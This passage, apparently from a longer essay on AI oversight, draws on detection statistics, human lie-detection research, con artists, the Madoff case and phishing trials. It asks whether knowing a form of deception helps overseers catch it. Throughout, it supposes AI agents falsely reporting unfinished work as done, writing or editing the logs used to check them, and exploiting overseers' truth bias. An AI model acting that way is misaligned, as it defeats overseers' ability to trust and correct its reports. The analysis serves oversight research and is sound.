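The overlap between honest and deceptive behaviour also limits how accurate a detector can be. When lies and truths are equally common,

best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV).

TV is the *total variation distance*, which measures how much the observable behaviour of liars differs from that of truth-tellers. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never do the same thing. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives the same result as a minimum error rate of ½ (1 − TV).

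TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between each behaviour's share among lies and its share among truths. Suppose 60% of honest reports are detailed, 30% are brief and 10% are vague, while for deceptive reports the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.10 and the best possible accuracy is 55%.

An overseer reaches that figure by calling every vague report deceptive and every other report honest. She is then right about 20% of the lies and 90% of the truths, which averages to 55%. Years of experience with vague liars won't raise that average if she has only these three categories to go on. She can do no better than pick the likelier source for each kind of report, and she will be wrong whenever a report came from the other one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains that every test makes some errors unless the two groups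 have essentially no behaviour in common.

A related limit holds whatever the base rate. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state it for detectors that separate machine-written text from human writing, but the mathematics applies to any two sources:

hit rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV.

Once a detector has reached this limit, it can catch more lies only by accusing more honest people.

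TV depends on both how the liar behaves and what the overseer observes. For the report "Done, all tests pass", TV may be 0 if the overseer sees only the report and close to 1 if she also sees the log. Extra evidence can raise TV and never lowers it, although an overseer may use it badly.

### An example with 10,000 statements

Suppose an overseer must judge 10,000 statements, 100 of which are lies. In a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, unaided people on average identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. The table compares judges like these with a detector that is right 74.4% of the time on both lies and truths, a rate taken from research on structured lie-detection methods.

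| | Unaided judges | Detector right 74.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged, out of 100 | 47 | about 74 |
| Truths flagged, out of 9,900 | 3,861 | about 2,534 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Share of lies among unflagged statements | 0.9% | 0.3% |

When the unaided judges flag a statement, the chance that it is a lie rises only from 1% to 1.2%. A flag from the better detector raises it to nearly 3%, so over 97% of that detector's flags still fall on honest statements.

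There are 99 truths for every lie here, so half the flags will be right only if a lie is 99 times as likely as a truth to be flagged. This likelihood ratio is about 1.2 for the judges and about 2.9 for the detector. For half their flags to be right while they still caught 47 lies, the judges could raise only 47 false alarms, but they raise 3,861.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide in these conditions. Someone who believes everything judges 99% of the 10,000 statements correctly, while the detector judges only 74.4% correctly but is more useful.

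The 1% base rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) followed 632 people for 91 days and found that lies made up 7% of their communication. At that base rate, about 8% of the judges' flags and about 18% of the detector's would be correct. But almost 90% of the lies were little white lies, so more serious lies made up a little under 1% of communication. These figures are for people, and an AI system's base rate could be far higher or lower depending on the system and the task.

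Adjusting a detector's threshold doesn't help much either. The National Research Council describes a test that catches 50% of deceivers while wrongly flagging 12% of honest people. With a lower threshold for flagging, the same test catches 88% of deceivers but wrongly flags 50% of honest people. Applied to the 10,000 statements, about 4% of flags would be correct at the higher threshold and under 2% at the lower one.

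The base rate matters more than either the threshold or the accuracy of the test. In one of the Council's calculations, half of a group of suspects are guilty, and so are 81% of those a test flags. When the same test screens a workforce with one deceiver in a thousand, only 0.4% of those it flags are deceivers. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, even a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in the field would flag 1,606 people to find 8 of them. The Council adds that nothing in the test results would distinguish those spies from the honest employees flagged with them. Its members knew what kind of deceiver they were discussing, but this did not narrow the list.

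### Familiar but missed, unfamiliar but caught

Knowing a form and catching a case can come apart in both directions, as these invented examples from an accounts department illustrate:

| | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar form** | An employee pads an expense claim with a receipt from a restaurant that was closed that day. | An employee pads an expense claim with a receipt that looks like all the others. |
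| **Unfamiliar form** | An employee invents a new kind of fraud, and at the end of the month money is missing. | An employee invents a new kind of fraud that leaves the books balanced. |

An accountant can discover that money is missing without knowing how the fraud worked, because the balance differs from what it should be. She can identify the method afterwards. But when a receipt looks ordinary, knowing how fraud is committed with receipts gives her no reason to suspect that one.

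Familiarity with a form of deception can still make someone more likely to catch a case of it. The accountant probably checked the restaurant's opening hours because she had seen padded expense claims before. But a more careful employee would have picked a day when the restaurant was open, and the check would have found nothing.

### Knowing where to look

Those who expect familiar deception to be catchable can reasonably reply that knowing its form helps an overseer decide where to look. If she knows that agents claim to have finished work they haven't done, she can check the places where such a claim is likely to be false. No sensible overseer would judge 10,000 statements by how they sound.

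The arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 statements came after a software tool had failed, and that 60 of these 200 are lies, out of 100 lies in total. The base rate in this group is then 30%. The detector that is right 74.4% of the time would flag about 45 lies and 36 truths in the group, so about 55% of its flags would be right, up from under 3%. This improvement comes from the overseer using the same detector where lies are more common. Polygraphs show a similar contrast. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reports that they perform well above chance, though far from perfectly, in investigations of specific, known events, but are too inaccurate for screening employees.

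This works only if the overseer can find the 200 statements without first spotting the lies. Here, she needs a record of tool failures that the agent cannot edit or leave out. She also has to accept that this search will miss the 40 lies outside the group.

Detecting a case of deception also requires a question with a definite answer. When investigators ask about a particular event, they know which facts would make an answer true. In employee screening, as the National Research Council notes, the questions have to be generic, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and neither side may be sure what counts as a truthful answer. Similarly, a log can settle whether an AI system opened file 37, but not whether it is being honest with its users.

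A lie detector must also suit the kind of lie being told. When Goyal and colleagues gave their detectors full access to the language models' internal activity and the most training data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. An overseer who knows where to look for one kind of lie may therefore know little about where to look for another.

Several weak checks can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. If each has the detector's likelihood ratio of 2.9, four of them together give a ratio of about 71 and five give over 200, which exceeds the 99 needed in the example. But five readings of the same report are far from independent, because a well-written lie will get past all of them for the same reason. Tool logs, file histories and a second run of the tests are better candidates for independent checks.

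Someone also has to run the checks even when nothing seems suspicious, and then follow up what they find. In places such as airports, lies may be rare and false alarms correspondingly numerous, so Sporer and Ulatowska (2021) conclude in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* that lie-detection methods may serve there only as a first screen before a more thorough investigation. This is practical if the investigation means opening a log, but much less so if it takes a week of an engineer's time.

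Another way to strengthen weak evidence is to collect many statements from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues show that even when two sources are hard to tell apart from one sample, the total variation distance between them approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows. This works well for deciding whether a social media account belongs to a person or a bot, since every post comes from the same kind of author. It is harder with an agent that lies in one report out of a hundred, because the honest reports reduce the average difference a hundredfold. By their formula, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the single-sample distance, so an overseer would need about 10,000 times as many reports as she would for an agent that always lied. With enough reports she might establish that the agent sometimes lies, but she would still have to check the reports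 against something else to find out which ones were lies.

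## How well people tell lies from truths

The unaided judges in the 10,000-statement example flag 47% of lies and 39% of truths. These rates are averages for real people, taken from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Bond and DePaulo searched for every suitable experiment, published or not, and found 206 documents, the earliest from 1941. In these, 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. All the speakers were human, so the results can't settle how visible an AI system's lies are, but they do test the missing premise on the kind of deceiver people know best.

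### What 54% means

In a typical experiment, researchers recorded 16 people, some lying and some telling the truth, for a little under a minute each. About 40 judges, usually students, then watched the recordings and called each statement a lie or a truth. In nearly all the experiments, half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Bond and DePaulo kept only experiments in which the judges had no help. They left out any in which the judges were trained, were told what to pay attention to, already knew the speaker, or had polygraph records or a systematic coding of the speaker's behaviour.

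On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of truths and 47% of lies. This is certainly better than chance. When Bond and DePaulo gave more weight to more precise results, the average was 53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.3% to 53.6%. More than three quarters of the 292 groups that gave lie-or-truth verdicts scored above 50%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. Results varied widely among small studies but were close to the average in large ones, and accuracy was 54.3% in the largest, which had 10,304 judgments. Bond and DePaulo therefore think luck is the most likely explanation when a researcher occasionally reports 70%.

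Even with this much certainty, the result is of little use. On 100 statements, half of them lies, the average judge gets 54 right, while guessing would get 50 right on average. When the judge calls a statement a lie, she is right about 56% of the time, even though lies make up a far larger share of these statements than of those most people hear in a day.

Psychologists also express the result in a way that makes it sound better. They take the difference between how truthful the truths and the lies seemed, and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the judges' scores spread. The result, called *d*, was about 0.39 over all 384 groups of judges, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. Judges accepted 61% of truths and a little over 52% of lies, a gap of about nine percentage points. This gap is fairly large compared with the differences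 between judges, but an overseer who judged as well as they did would be only about nine percentage points more likely to accept a true report than a false one.

### Truth bias

People in these experiments called about 57% of statements true, although usually only half were. This is *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements true more often than false, regardless of whether they are. It explains nearly all of the difference between people's 61% accuracy on truths and 47% accuracy on lies. A judge who can't tell lies from truths at all and calls 57% of statements true at random will be right about 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies, or 50% overall. The real judges did about four points better on each, so they had a slight ability to tell the two apart and a habit of believing people, but no special gift for recognizing honesty.

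Greater suspicion mostly replaces one kind of error with another. Groups of judges that caught more of the lies tended to believe fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that judges' suspicion varied across studies much more than their ability to tell lies from truths.

Truth bias also means that accuracy depends on how many lies there are to find. If *b* is the base rate of lies, and judges keep the same habits,

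accuracy = 61% × (1 − *b*) + 47% × *b*.

Someone who hears almost nothing but truths will be right about 61% of the time, and someone who hears almost nothing but lies about 47%. The 54% figure comes from setting *b* at one half, which experimenters do for convenience. In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), Levine and Serota reanalysed the same data to examine truth bias and the implications of the usual half-and-half base rate. The *veracity effect* is people's higher accuracy on truths. They worked from truth-default theory. By Levine's account, most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so a habit of believing others serves people well except with those few.

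The formula assumes that liars turn up at random, which favors the judge. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars who can choose where to lie will do so where people are most trusting. Training could produce the same pattern in an AI system, without the system choosing it, if false reports scored well mainly on tasks that nobody checks.

Levine describes a truth default, in which people don't consider whether a statement is true. This differs somewhat from truth bias in the laboratory. On this view, disbelief takes deliberate effort, as the psychologist Daniel Gilbert also argued. An experiment that asks people to judge every statement makes them consider whether it is true, so the 57% reflects the bias that remains when people are thinking about lies.

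Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are more trusting than this in ordinary life. In the few studies where the speaker talked directly to the judge, judges called 65% of statements true, about ten percentage points more than when the speaker talked to somebody else. They attribute this to a reluctance to imply that the person in front of you is a liar. People may not feel that reluctance towards a coding agent.

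Other explanations of the bias would apply more easily to AI systems. One is that people judge by mental shortcuts, so the bias might depend on how long they have to think. *The Source of the Truth Bias* describes three experiments in which the bias declined, but the decline was unrelated to the time available. A fourth experiment supported a different explanation, that people lean towards belief when a statement seems internally consistent. If so, people would tend to believe an agent's report of work it never did as long as the report didn't contradict itself.

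### Whether some people are better judges

A few people could be very good at detecting lies even though the average is 54%. Some researchers have reported finding such people, and members of the US Secret Service and some clinical psychologists have scored above chance. But on a short test, some people can get high scores by luck. If 1,000 people judged 12 statements by tossing a coin, about 19 would get at least ten right.

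People who are skilled at telling lies from truths should do well again on a second set of statements. In 2008 the two psychologists behind the 54% figure published an analysis of 247 groups of judges that tested for this consistency. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the results. The analysis used coefficient alpha, which approaches 1 when people who do well on one part of a test also do well on the others. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, but for judges' accuracy it was 0.13. People who did well at recognizing truths were, if anything, slightly worse at recognizing lies.

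Experience doesn't seem to create the skill either. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which professionals, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors, judged the same statements as lay people. The professionals were no more accurate, and the tiny difference (*d* = −0.025) favored the lay people. Across all the studies, including those that tested only one of the two groups, professionals were right 54.5% of the time and others 53.3%, but most of that gap disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the experiments. Professionals did accept fewer statements as true, 52% against 56%.

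This is about as close as the research comes to testing whether familiarity with deception helps someone detect a particular case of it. A detective has surely heard more kinds of lie than a first-year student, but here she had only a minute of a stranger talking to go on, and her extra knowledge gave her almost no advantage. On the job, she could check the story against other evidence, for example by calling the restaurant to ask whether the suspect had been there.

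Law and colleagues thought that differences in skill might emerge if judges couldn't understand the words and had to rely on voices and faces. They had English-speaking students judge 12 recordings of people speaking German, and tested the students' intelligence, hearing and ability to read emotions. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of these predicted accuracy. Alpha, a measure of consistency, was only 0.15 for the judges' accuracy, but 0.94 for how often each recording was judged correctly. In a second study, with native German speakers and 18 recordings, the two figures were 0.03 and 0.97.

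The alphas of 0.94 for recordings and 0.15 for judges somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two. Alpha rises with the number of judgments behind each score, and in the first study each recording's score drew on 123 judgments while each judge's drew on 12. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, gives a reliability per judgment of about 0.11 for recordings and 0.01 for judges in the first study, and about 0.22 and 0.002 in the second. So who is speaking still matters much more than who is judging.

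Nearly all the speakers appeared only as liars or only as truth-tellers, so someone who looked honest could count as "easy to judge" just because they were telling the truth, and would have been hard to judge if they were lying. Similarly, Science News' *Lie defectives* reported that in the 2008 analysis, people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who seemed less credible.

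Adding more overseers won't necessarily help. Among the native German speakers, 90% judged the easiest recording correctly, but only 18% were right about the hardest. If all 117 of them had voted on the hardest one, the majority would have been wrong.

If this carries over to AI systems, which model people use would matter more than who reads its reports. A company would gain very little by searching its staff for a gifted lie-spotter, but an update that made the model sound more confident could change how many of its false reports everyone accepts. Nobody in these studies judged an AI system, so this is an extrapolation.

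### Wrong cues or weak cues

The nine-point gap between truths and lies shows that judges could see some difference, but not how much more they could have seen, because they may have been looking at the wrong cues. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) set out to determine whether people fail for that reason or because the visible differences are too small to be much use to anybody. The first problem would be easier to fix, since people can be told which cues to look for.

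What people say about lying supports the first explanation. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars behave differently with their eyes, but eye behavior is nearly worthless as a cue. People don't always know what guides their own judgments, so Hartwig and Bond ignored what judges said and looked at which speakers the judges disbelieved. Using 153 sets of speakers, they calculated how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with being judged deceptive, and compared this with earlier figures on how strongly the cues correlated with actually lying. In the selected results below, positive correlations mean that the cue goes with deception and negative ones that it goes with honesty.

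| The speaker or statement | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| seems ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| is detailed | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Nearly half of the cues influenced the judges more than looking away did, despite its fame as a sign of lying. Cues that made speakers less believable also tended to be signs of lying. Over the 57 cues with data on both, the correlation between a cue's link to being disbelieved and its link to lying was 0.59, and in studies that measured both on the same speakers it was 0.72. Hartwig and Bond found no sign that people read any cue backwards, but they did find overconfidence in the cues. The average strength of a cue was 0.25 for being disbelieved and 0.09 for lying,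 so people respond to mostly sensible signs as though they were nearly three times as informative as they are.

Those figures treat one cue at a time. To see what limits accuracy when people combine cues, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgments made from uncertain signs, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms. It breaks accuracy into three parts:

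*r* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *G*.

Here *r* is the correlation between judging that someone is lying and that person's actually lying. *R*₁ measures how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the cues, so it reflects how much the cues give away. *R*₂ measures how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts, which depends on how consistently they use the cues. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high if judges give the cues roughly the right relative weights. With Hartwig and Bond's averages, the equation becomes

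0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The first number on the right is the smallest, so the weakness of the cues limits accuracy the most. If training gave judges perfect weights, raising *G* to 1, accuracy would rise from 0.21 to only about 0.23. If they also applied those weights with perfect consistency, it would reach 0.36, the most that the cues allow. Accuracy would be about 0.47, even if judges used the cues no better than they do now, if lying were as predictable from cues as the things people judge in other lens-model studies, where *R*₁ averages 0.80.

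The equation is less precise than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond did not measure *G* directly. They got 0.93 by dividing the accuracy figure by the other two, which assumes that the part of lying the cues don't predict is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't predict. When they replace that assumption with typical values from other research, they get a *G* between 0.73 and 0.86. Bad weighting could then reduce accuracy more, but it would still be the smallest of the three limits.

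*R*₁ also covers only cues that researchers thought to code. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.65 in the middle half of the studies, so some lies produced considerably stronger cues than others.

For human liars in these conditions, the missing premise is true but weak, because lies differ visibly from truths only by a small amount that varies by setting. The lens model doesn't specify what *R*₁ should be for an AI agent's reports. It might be higher, if training has left the agent with a verbal habit that appears only when it is covering up a failure, or it might be close to zero.

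The first row of the table shows that judges disbelieved speakers who seemed incompetent more than almost any other speakers. Yet seeming competent was almost unrelated to telling the truth, though this second figure comes from only three small studies. Language models can sound competent about nearly anything, so an overseer who judges their reports the same way will tend to believe them, whether or not they are true.

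### Stakes, questions and rating scales

In 20 studies that varied speakers' motivation to be believed, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to tell from truths (*d* = 0.17). Across the whole literature, judges were right 53.9% of the time about motivated speakers and 53.4% about the others. These small differences are relevant to the common criticism that laboratory lies are too trivial to reveal much, because a student who fibs about her favourite film has nothing to lose, whereas a murderer has a great deal to hide and may show the strain. Bond and DePaulo note that researchers have also studied real murderers' lies.

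High stakes have a clearer effect on how honest people look, whether or not they are lying. On silent video, judges believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a stereotype of liars as anxious and ashamed. Anyone who is afraid of not being believed starts to fit that stereotype, while a liar with an easy conscience doesn't.

The objection about stakes probably matters less for AI systems than for people. It depends on fear or guilt showing in a liar's behaviour, and it is hard to see what would reveal a lie in the same way in a coding agent's written report.

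A better objection is that real overseers can ask questions and check facts. Bond and DePaulo agree and add that the experiments hide the speaker's motives, which people routinely consider outside the laboratory. Jurors, for example, discount an expert witness's testimony when they learn that she was paid. The experiments also make everyone lie on instruction, including people who rarely lie, and leave out the physical evidence and third parties that expose most lies in ordinary life, often weeks or months later.

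In controlled comparisons, people who talked with the speaker did not tell lies from truths significantly better than people who only watched. To improve on 54%, a judge needs something she can compare with the facts. Levine counts more than two dozen experiments since 2006 in which people did much better without relying on cues and demeanour. These don't overturn the 54% figure, because the judges were doing a different task.

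Some researchers have blamed the yes-or-no question instead. A judge who is slightly suspicious and one who is certain both have to answer "lie", so a scale from, say, 1 to 7 might reveal sensitivity that a forced choice misses. Early reviews seemed to support this, with *d* at 0.86 in one and above 1 in two others. Bond and DePaulo had far more data, including 107 groups that used rating scales, and found a lower *d* with rating scales (0.34) than with yes-or-no answers (0.41).

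Levine thinks the idea survives because of an unfair comparison. The 54% figure is highly statistically significant, but one side quotes it only as a percentage, which sounds hopeless, while the other quotes a statistically significant difference in ratings, which sounds like an ability. The same mistake makes indirect measures such as confidence look better than they are. Judges feel surer of their verdicts about truths than about lies, but this difference (*d* = 0.30) is smaller than the one in the verdicts themselves.

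### Which overseers this describes

The 54% figure applies to an overseer in a particular position:

- She doesn't know the source well and has no special training or method.
- She has to decide on the spot, from what the source says and how it says it.
- She can't check the facts, see a record of what happened or learn what the source stands to gain.
- About half of what she hears is false.

Take away the last condition and the separate rates, 47% and 61%, are a better guide than the average.

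Among people who oversee AI systems, the closest match to the judges in the experiments is a user who accepts or rejects an agent's final report without opening anything else. A reviewer who reads chat transcripts with the tool records removed is in a similar position. Having only text probably reduces their accuracy little, since people in the experiments who read a transcript told lies from truths about as well as people who saw and heard the speaker, and better than people who watched a silent video. But transcripts record speech, with its false starts and hesitations, whereas an agent's report is more like a prepared statement, and judges found prepared lies slightly harder to tell from truths.

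Someone who works with the same model every day knows how it usually sounds. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. Other comparisons suggest that familiarity also makes people a bit more trusting.

The figure does not apply to a developer who reads the log or reruns the tests, because she doesn't have to judge the report by how it sounds. It also does not apply to an automated monitor, even one that reads only the report. A program can give each cue the same weight every time, which would remove the limit set by human inconsistency, but it would still need cues that separate false reports from honest ones.

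## Con artists and phishing: known tactics that still succeed

Fraud is a better test of whether familiarity protects people than lie-detection experiments are, because fraud targets often know the trick, while judges in the experiments have no particular trick to watch for. Some targets have read about the trick, others have been trained on it, and a few have already lost money to it.

### Three-card monte

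Three-card monte is a street swindle disguised as a betting game. Stajano and Wilson (2009) describe it in *Understanding scam victims*. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher at the University of Cambridge. Paul Wilson performed scams on members of the public for *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that filmed the victims with hidden cameras and then returned their money.

The *operator* shows the player three cards, including a winning card, say the queen of hearts. He turns them face down, moves them around in full view and invites the player to bet on where the queen is. A correct guess pays the amount of the bet. The operator can cheat by using sleight of hand to make the queen seem to land in one place while sending it to another.

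Wilson, who has watched many crews at work, says it is impossible to tell whether an experienced operator has made this switch. Many people claim they can beat the game because they know about the switch, but knowing that false throws exist doesn't help them decide whether a particular throw was false.

The switch is also the least important part of the swindle. Most of the people around the table are accomplices, or *shills*, and they are performing for the *mark*, the passer-by whose money they want. A crew might proceed like this:

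1. A shill bets and wins, which suggests that the game is honest.
2. Another shill loses on an easy shuffle. The mark followed the queen correctly and now feels cleverer than the other players.
3. The mark starts betting. If he picks the right card, a shill makes a larger bet and the operator takes that one instead.
4. While the operator looks away, a shill bends a corner of the queen. The mark thinks he can't lose and bets heavily.
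5. The bent card turns out to be a loser, because a skilled operator can move the bend from one card to another while mixing them.
6. A shill pretends to have seen the police, or the operator "notices" the bent corner, accuses the mark of cheating and closes the game.

According to Stajano and Wilson, three-card monte crews never pay a mark, and they accept his bet only when he has picked a losing card. Marks have lost thousands of dollars to the bent-corner trick alone.

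Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that anyone who has heard of the bent corner is safe from it. But crews have other ways to make a mark think he is in on a trick, such as smearing lipstick on the winning shell in a shell game. A mark who knows only about the switch in monte still believes he could win. If he knew that every bet loses, he could refuse to play without having to spot the switch.

Even justified suspicion doesn't help someone who can't act on it. In New York, Wilson saw a crew invite a woman to the table while two shills kept her suspicious husband at the back of the crowd. By the time he got her attention, she had lost all her money. After the television series made Wilson recognizable, crews began moving him to the back too.

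### A short list of very old tricks

In the counterfeit-pen con, a man posing as a police officer warns a barman about forged banknotes and offers him a special pen for detecting them. He demonstrates that it writes green on a genuine note and grey on ordinary paper. Later, an accomplice asks the barman to change three forged £20 notes into tens. The barman tests all three, and the pen writes green each time because the "officer" left him an ordinary green marker.

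The barman knew about forgery and checked the notes before taking them, but his means of checking came from the forgers. A user who checks an agent's report against a log the agent wrote has the same problem.

A precaution can also fail when the suspicion behind it is correct. In Las Vegas, Wilson posed as a parking valet, and a Cadillac driver refused to let him park the car because he had been ripped off before. Wilson complimented the car, told the driver to park it at the front himself, saying he would keep an eye on it, and then asked for the keys. The driver handed them over and walked into the restaurant, and Wilson drove the car away.

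Stajano and Wilson trace scams like these to seven principles:

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Distraction | While the mark watches the cards, an accomplice picks his pocket. |
| Social compliance | The barman accepts the pen because a police officer offers it. |
| Herd | Everyone else at the monte table seems to be playing happily. |
| Dishonesty | A mark who bet on a bent card can't easily complain to the police. |
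| Deception | A thief in a fluorescent jacket passes for a car park attendant. |
| Need and greed | Hopeful musicians pay a fake talent scout. |
| Time | The mark has to pay now or lose the chance of a reward. |

In *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011), a later version, Stajano and Wilson drop Deception from their list and add Kindness, since many victims are only trying to help. They say that almost all of the hundreds of frauds they documented rely on a handful of principles like these, which fraudsters were using centuries before computers. Their list also largely agrees with lists from a study of postal scams and from research on salespeople. The props change more than the principles do. Victor Lustig, who "sold" the Eiffel Tower in 1925, also sold a machine that supposedly printed $100 bills. For *The Real Hustle*, Wilson sold a plastic box that supposedly added £50 to a London travel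 card.

Anybody could learn the whole list in an afternoon, but the principles, like flattery, are also common in honest dealings. Real police officers give shopkeepers advice, and real discounts have deadlines. Stajano and Wilson give the example of a bank whose security department tells customers never to click on links in emails, while its marketing department sends them emails full of links.

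These stories show that people can know a trick and still fall for it, but not how often they do. Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that the material began as a television show, not a controlled experiment. Nobody counted the people who walked past the monte table. When the programme set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one applicant, who worked with the London police to help fraud victims, refused to give any that a thief could use, and the producer cut her from the broadcast.

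### Sixteen years of warnings about Madoff

Professional overseers have more time than a passer-by and can demand records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had both advantages in overseeing Bernard Madoff. His investment business was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with new investors' money instead of profits. Fraudsters had been running such schemes for many decades before his collapsed.

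The SEC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigated why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that the SEC received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008, when Madoff confessed. During that period, it carried out three examinations and two investigations related to his investment business.

Some of the complaints to the SEC about Madoff were specific. One reached the agency in different versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2003, a hedge fund manager pointed out that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's results with the strategy he claimed to use. In 2004, SEC examiners found emails in which another firm's staff had worked out from public information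 that the options market was too small for the trades Madoff claimed to be making. The examiners thought the emails showed "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

Monte players can't see the switch, but Madoff's fraud did differ visibly from an honest business, and several outsiders noticed. The SEC's failure came afterwards. According to the experts who advised Kotz, the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to verify the trades through an independent third party. The SEC never did this, although it came close several times:

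- In 1992, it wanted records kept by the Depository Trust Company, an independent body that could have shown whether the trades had happened. It got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but never sent it. They said the data would take too long to review.
- In the other examination, an official asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said had gone through it. The institution replied that there had been no activity in the account. The official didn't follow this up, and the examiners working under him said he never showed them the reply.

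Examiners also caught Madoff contradicting himself, but they either let it pass or asked him to explain and accepted even implausible answers. Like the barman with his pen, they relied on evidence from the person they were supposed to be checking. Hedgeweek reported that Kotz called the SEC's failure to verify the trades independently its "most egregious" lapse.

Only some of the SEC staff who missed Bernard Madoff's huge Ponzi scheme seem to have understood such schemes. In 1992, the SEC suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that all of the associate's investments went through Madoff. It made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, but apparently never considered that Madoff might have taken that money from other clients. Later staff may have known less. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that some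 were junior people who didn't understand Ponzi schemes or options trading. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the work, so corruption doesn't seem to explain the failure.

The examinations in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running, in which a trader uses advance knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. This is also a well-known kind of fraud, but it was the wrong one to look for, and it drew attention away from whether any trading was taking place. An overseer with a list of familiar deceptions still has to choose which to look for.

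Madoff is famous because his fraud lasted so long, and Ponzi schemes that regulators close in their first year get much less attention. His case is therefore little evidence of how often the SEC misses Ponzi schemes. It also gives some support to the view that knowing the form of a deception helps overseers catch it. Anyone who took the possibility of a Ponzi scheme seriously would have known to ask whether the trades existed, and Kotz thinks there is an excellent chance that asking the Depository Trust Company directly would have exposed the fraud in 1992.

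### Phishing tests on trained staff

Phishing experiments measure how often people are fooled, which accounts of famous frauds do not. Phishers send emails that appear to come from a trusted source to get the reader to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Companies routinely send simulated phishing emails to their own employees, and anyone who clicks gets a short lesson on what they should have noticed.

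*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a randomized trial of these lessons at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month, from a set of ten. The researchers counted a click on the link as a failure. They divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. Control group members who clicked saw an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise, and the content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

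Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a far bigger difference, as these six examples show:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
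| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

All ten emails use the same form of deception, in which a false sender gives the reader a reason to click. Fewer than one person in fifty fell for the email about a suspended account, one of the best-known phishing stories, while nearly one in three fell for the one about vacation policy. Familiarity may explain some of this difference, but most employees presumably also care more about their holidays than about their passwords, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

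The trial compared more training with less, so it doesn't show how people who had never heard of phishing would do. Everyone in the trial, including the control group, had to take a yearly security course that dealt heavily with phishing, and in an average month about 84% were up to date. How recently they had taken the course was not significantly related to whether they clicked.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. A defender of training could fairly say that the trial tested unread web pages. There is some support for this, since people who had completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later than people in the same groups who hadn't. Careful people may be more likely to finish a lesson, but those who completed a fixed page of advice showed no such advantage, which Ho and colleagues take as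 a sign that the interactive lessons did teach something.

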